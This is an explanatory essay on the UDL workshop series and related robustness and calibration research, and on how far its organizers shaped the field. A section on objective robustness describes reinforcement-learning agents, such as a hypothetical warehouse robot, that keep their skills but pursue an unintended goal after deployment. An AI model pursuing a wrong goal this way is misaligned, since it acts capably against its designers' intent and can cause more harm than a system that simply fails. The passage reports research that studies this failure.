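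The library defines each benchmark as a network design, a training dataset and a fixed set of measurements. It includes tested training programs, whose default settings are the best its developers found, and documents how to tune and evaluate a method. A researcher with a new idea can copy one of these programs and change only the relevant part.

At its release, the library held 83 baselines covering 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five measurements for each. The tasks included classifying CIFAR and ImageNet images, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, classifying users' requests to a digital assistant, and detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and several methods that approximate ensembles with less computation.

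Those totals overstate how complete the release was. According to Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, only the retina baselines initially came with full results and final trained models. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to the library's code on April 29, 2025, nearly four years after the paper, along with 122 open issues. Google had not archived the project by then. Someone was still maintaining the code in spring 2025, but one change is weak evidence of active development and doesn't show whether the library is still maintained in late 2026.

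### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shift?

A network that handles digitally added fog may still fail on photographs from a different source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined this by testing 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Its natural shifts used only unmodified pictures. One was ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of the same researchers had earlier helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Networks do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

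Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its standard test score by a trend line through 78 ordinary models. If ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 69% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Like relative mCE, this separates robustness from general accuracy, but it compares each model with many others instead of just AlexNet.

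The trend on ImageNetV2 was almost perfectly regular, and few models rose above it. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than the trend.

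Hendrycks and other researchers came to a more favorable view of artificial changes in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through randomly altered image-processing networks. Combining it with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C to 53.6%, from the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported.

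The combination also helped on ImageNet-R, a natural shift made up of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its error rate was 53.2%, compared with 62.8% for a network trained on ten times as much data. But the network with more data did better on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. It got 11.4% right, compared with 3.9% for the network trained on altered pictures.

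Taori and colleagues tested the same combination on ImageNet-R and also found that it worked, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Some models trained on extra data did better, reaching up to 29.1 points. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far the benefit extends. Altered training pictures probably make a network rely less on fine texture, which would help it recognize a painted dog but not help much with another ordinary photograph of a dog.

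*Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller and colleagues (2021), supports the more skeptical side. As Abe and colleagues describe it, the study found that a network's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data, and that few training methods do better than predicted. The relationship can fail under severe artificial corruption, which is another reason not to treat corruption as representative of shift in general. A good mCE is still useful evidence about a camera that has to work in fog or with a dirty lens, but it is poor evidence that a network will cope with a new collection of clear photographs.

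### Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks later helped create *Humanity's Last Exam*, a language model benchmark that also measures calibration. The benchmark, which Phan and colleagues released in January 2025, has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects. It tests models' confidence on these questions but does not measure how their performance changes under dataset shift.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has each model give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The model states this confidence as part of its response, rather than having it read from the softmax, so it can be inaccurate even if the model's internal probabilities are informative. The score is a root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. In the earlier example with gaps of 5 and 10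 points, the ECE was 7 and the root-mean-square error is 7.4.

All the models in the original study were poorly calibrated. Later that year, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reported calibration errors above 70% for most models, but argued against using calibration error to measure hallucination. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration score is perfect when it invents all the answers and the worst possible when all of them are right.

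Mistakes in the questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam made models look more overconfident than they were. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026) reports Gemini 3 Pro's results before and after corrections.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full exam, original | 40.4% | 56% |
| Full exam, corrected | 48.2% | 49% |
| Revised questions only, original | 19.0% | 74% |
| Revised questions only, corrected | 48.9% | 45% |

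A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 60% on the original exam and 52% on the corrected one. Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly better, so its stated confidence did little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The corrections lowered its calibration error by about as much as they raised its accuracy. Models released later in 2026 answer more of the exam correctly, so their calibration error could be lower even if they are no better at recognizing their own mistakes.

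## What the workshop's records show about the organizers' influence

In each of the three years, the organizers described the workshop as a way to "help identify fundamentally important directions on robust and reliable deep learning". Its calls for papers, schedules and paper lists provide some evidence of whether they succeeded in shaping their field. But this evidence is only observational, because nobody can rerun those years with different organizers.

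### Changes in the calls for papers

The 2018 forerunner, Uncertainty in Deep Learning, was mostly about probabilistic models. None of the 26 titles in its *Accepted Papers* mentions distribution shift, anomalies or out-of-distribution inputs. Its *Schedule* does include a talk by Sergey Levine on "Robustness, Uncertainty, and Safety" in systems that learn by trial and error.

In 2019, the new organizers made robustness to damaged and manipulated inputs one of their four aims. Of all the changes in the calls, this one has the clearest connection to the organizers' own work. The emailed call for the ICML workshop refers to "adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions", while the official description by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has "adversarial and common corruptions". "Common corruptions" also appears in the title of the ImageNet-C paper, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published that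 year. Hendrycks, Dietterich and Gilmer had all just become organizers, and Gilmer wanted researchers to study robustness to both kinds of corruption together.

The call that Lakshminarayanan emailed in March 2020 added benchmarks and protocols for testing models under distribution shift as a separate aim. It also separated detecting a shift from staying accurate under one, which the 2019 call had combined. Snoek joined that year, soon after he and Lakshminarayanan had helped test uncertainty methods on corrupted images, so the new aim may reflect that project. However, the match with the organizers' research is looser than in 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich already had a benchmark for shift in 2019, but the organizers did not make benchmarks an aim then.

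"Security" disappeared from the list of topics in 2020, the year Gilmer stopped being an organizer. This made little difference to what people submitted. A dozen titles at the 2020 workshop still contain the word "adversarial".

In 2021 the organizers added an aim about causal mechanisms. If most of the 7s in a set of handwritten digits are in blue ink, a classifier may learn to treat blue as a sign of a 7. It will then make mistakes when other digits are written in blue. A classifier that relies only on the digit's shape, which is what makes it a 7, should not have this problem.

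The organizers described this aim more modestly on the workshop's own ICML page, as "improving robustness", than on the conference page, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote of causal mechanisms that can "guarantee robustness". The ICML page's list of topics is almost the same as the 2020 list and does not include causality. None of the 108 titles in the 2021 list of *Accepted Papers* contains the word "causal".

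Silvia Chiappa and Sebastian Nowozin joined the organizers that year, so one of them may have suggested the causal aim. The timing is the only evidence for this in the workshop's records. Nowozin's two papers at the workshop were about Bayesian methods, and Chiappa had none there. Other researchers had raised the idea earlier. The workshop book from ICML (2019) lists "A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks" at a different workshop, and a paper on "causal matching" appeared at the UDL workshop in 2020. The organizers may have added the aim because contributors were already working on it.

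### The invited speakers

The workshop had five invited speakers each year, and three of the fifteen had clear ties to the organizers. Dawn Song, who spoke about adversarial machine learning in 2019, wrote papers with Hendrycks, including the one that introduced ImageNet-A. Gilmer returned as a speaker in 2020 with a talk called "Why Adversarial Examples Feel Like Bugs". Dustin Tran, who spoke in 2021, had organized the 2018 meeting with Lakshminarayanan and co-wrote two papers with him at the 2020 workshop.

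The 2019 abstracts in ICML's workshop book show how far the other talks were from the organizers' research. Kilian Weinberger's talk was close to it on calibration. He argued that deep networks are often badly calibrated but that this is easy to fix. He then turned to fairness, which none of the calls mentions. His results show that a medical model that has to be calibrated for two groups of patients can equalize only one kind of error between them, such as the share of sick patients it misses. Even that can require replacing some of an existing model's predictions with random ones.

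Max Welling presented a Bayesian method that learns which data points depend on one another, instead of setting prior probabilities for a network's parameters. His talk would have suited the 2018 meeting equally well. Terrance Boult discussed open-set recognition, which also deals with inputs from unknown classes but has its own methods. He described the limits of OpenMax, his group's first attempt at an open-set deep network, and showed how another technique from his group could attack it. The fifth speaker, Suchi Saria, discussed the safety of predictors whose workings are hidden from users.

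The talk titles are a rougher guide for the later years. In 2020, Matthias Hein spoke about reliable machine learning, Finale Doshi-Velez about Bayesian uncertainty, Percy Liang about tradeoffs between robustness and accuracy, and Raquel Urtasun about self-driving cars. The subjects in 2021 were closer to the organizers' interests. Jinwoo Shin spoke about detecting novel inputs, Shiori Sagawa about methods and benchmarks for distribution shift, and Tran about modeling uncertainty at larger scales. Nazneen Rajani spoke about evaluating language models.

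The remaining talk in 2021, by Alec Radford, was about generalization and robustness in CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. CLIP differs from most of the organizers' methods, which add something to an ordinary classifier or change how it is trained.

Paper counts don't capture some of the organizers' influence, especially Dietterich's. He had no papers at the 2020 or 2021 workshop, but he moderated the 2019 panel and sat on the 2021 panel. The other 2021 panelists were Chelsea Finn, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Yarin Gal and Uri Shalit, none of whom ever organized the workshop.

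### How many papers the organizers wrote

ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* lists every paper at the 2020 meeting with its authors, and the workshop's own site does the same for 2018 and 2021. The 2019 schedule gives only the presenters' surnames, so we cannot count co-authors from it. The "detection" column in the table counts titles about detecting out-of-distribution inputs, anomalies, outliers or novelty.

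| Year | Papers | Co-written by that year's organizers | Detection titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| 2020 | 140 | 10 (7%) | 11 (8%) |
| 2021 | 108 | 5 (5%) | 23 (21%) |

The organizers therefore did not fill the program with their own papers, and most of the papers they wrote came from company laboratories. In 2020, Lakshminarayanan or Snoek was an author of eight of the organizers' ten papers, while Hendrycks and Li had one each. In 2021, Lakshminarayanan had three and Nowozin had two.

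None of the organizers' papers was among the six contributed talks in either year, or among the eight shorter spotlight talks in 2020. Chance could explain this, as could a policy of not giving talks to their own papers. If the six contributed talks had been picked at random each year, they would have included no organizers' papers in either year almost half the time. With the spotlights included, the probability falls to about a quarter.

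Hein was never an organizer but was more visible. He co-authored a contributed talk in each of the three years and was an invited speaker in 2020. The 2019 talk presented *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019), which helps explain the cat problem.

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. As an input moves away from the training data in any one direction, such a network's outputs eventually change at a constant rate. The gap between the two highest outputs then usually keeps growing, and so does the network's confidence. Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to have low confidence far from its data. Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and Dietterich among others, has a similar goal but uses real pictures as outliers.

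Among the topics in the paper lists, detection best fits the idea that the organizers were influential. It was Li's main research area and an important one for Hendrycks, and its share of the titles rose from zero in 2018 to about a fifth in 2021. The organizers wrote only two of the 23 detection papers in 2021, so most of the growth came from other researchers. Those researchers may have been following the organizers' lead, or they may have had their own reasons to work on an increasingly popular problem.

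Co-authorship is also a narrow measure because it leaves out students and close colleagues who published without an organizer. The lists do not give the number of rejected papers. Submissions did not have to be anonymous, so reviewers could often have known whose work they were reading. This could have allowed favoritism, but the counts contain no sign of it.

### Papers that challenged the organizers' methods

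The program included work that questioned the organizers' best-known results. In 2020, Taori and colleagues doubted that robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural shift. Their paper was listed directly after Hendrycks's *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which was more favorable to the idea. The 2021 workshop accepted a comparison of detectors by Tajwar and colleagues, *Accuracy on the Line*, and a paper by Schut and colleagues objecting to ensembles of wide networks.

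A contributed talk in 2019 challenged a measurement that the organizers relied on. According to its abstract in ICML's workshop book, the researchers compared ten ways of approximating a Bayesian neural network and found that common measures, such as log-likelihood on test data, can be misleading. A model can score well and still estimate uncertainty poorly in regions where the test set has few examples. Log-likelihood had provided some of the strongest evidence for deep ensembles.

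Another talk that year gave an example of such a region, the space between two separate groups of training examples. Mean-field variational inference, a popular Bayesian approximation, can be badly overconfident there. The researchers found that an older technique, the linearized Laplace approximation, did much better there in small networks.

The critical papers from 2020 and 2021 named here were posters, not talks, but so were all the organizers' own papers. Accepting the critical papers is good evidence that the organizers did not use the workshop just to promote their own methods. It also complicates the idea of influence, because a workshop can direct attention to a benchmark or method while also giving people a place to explain why it falls short.

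### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The 2021 workshop also accepted *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Koch, Langosco and colleagues on a kind of failure that the calls do not describe. Their agents, which learned by trial and error from rewards, kept their skills when the environment changed but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for reaching a red box, and during training the box is always on the last shelf. Going to the red box and going to the last shelf then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. If someone moves the box to the second shelf after training, the robot may drive past it, avoid every obstacle and stop at the last shelf.

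The workshop's usual measurements would not identify this problem. The robot would score low, but so would a robot that kept crashing into shelves. Measuring confidence would not help much either, because the robot could have high confidence at every turn and be right about how to reach the last shelf. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag the new arrangement, but it might also miss it, since the robot has seen the box and all the shelves before.

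This makes the failure different from the digit classifier's mistake with the cat. The classifier has no correct answer available, while the robot could easily reach the box. A capable agent with the wrong goal can also do more damage than one that stops working, because it keeps acting effectively.

The paper was one of only five in 2021 with reinforcement learning in the title or as the stated subject, and no organizer was an author. The organizers gave it an audience by accepting it, but the workshop's records contain no evidence that they prompted the research. They had not asked for work on goals, although such work fit their call under robustness to distribution shift.

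### Other explanations for the changes

Interest in uncertainty and robustness was growing well beyond this workshop. In June 2019, the month of the first UDL meeting, a computer vision conference held a workshop with an almost identical name. The papers in CVF's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Visual Learning* (2019) include one on reading chest X-rays with Bayesian networks. Hein's paper on overconfidence appeared at both workshops.

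Specialists in medical imaging had their own workshop series. MICCAI's *Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2020) announced that year's meeting and linked to one from 2019. Doctors need to know when a prediction is unreliable whether or not machine learning researchers hold a workshop on it, so at least some of the demand for work on uncertainty came from applications.

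The Bayesian part of the agenda also had an older workshop, on Bayesian deep learning, which NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, had hosted for three years before the 2019 edition. NeurIPS's *Bayesian Deep Learning* lists Welling and Gal, who both took part in UDL meetings, among the organizers, but none of UDL's own organizers. Snoek spoke there that December, a few months before he became a UDL organizer. The Bayesian workshop could therefore have influenced UDL just as easily as UDL influenced it.

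That workshop does less to explain the rest of UDL's program. Its summary is about representing uncertainty with probability theory and does not mention corruptions, detection of unfamiliar inputs or benchmarks for shift. UDL added those subjects to the 2018 agenda, and Hendrycks, Li and Dietterich had published on them.

These people may have become organizers because their subjects were already popular, which is harder to rule out. The softmax baseline and deep ensembles date from 2016 and ODIN from 2017, so researchers had two or three years to take them up before the first UDL meeting. In that case, the organizers' papers would match the calls just as well even if the workshop had changed nothing.

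The organizers' own accounts could help distinguish between these possibilities. Recordings exist of Li's opening remarks at the first two meetings, *Welcome* (2019) and *Opening Remarks* (2020). Planning emails would be better evidence, because they could show who proposed each aim and whether the idea came from an organizer's project or from papers others had already submitted.
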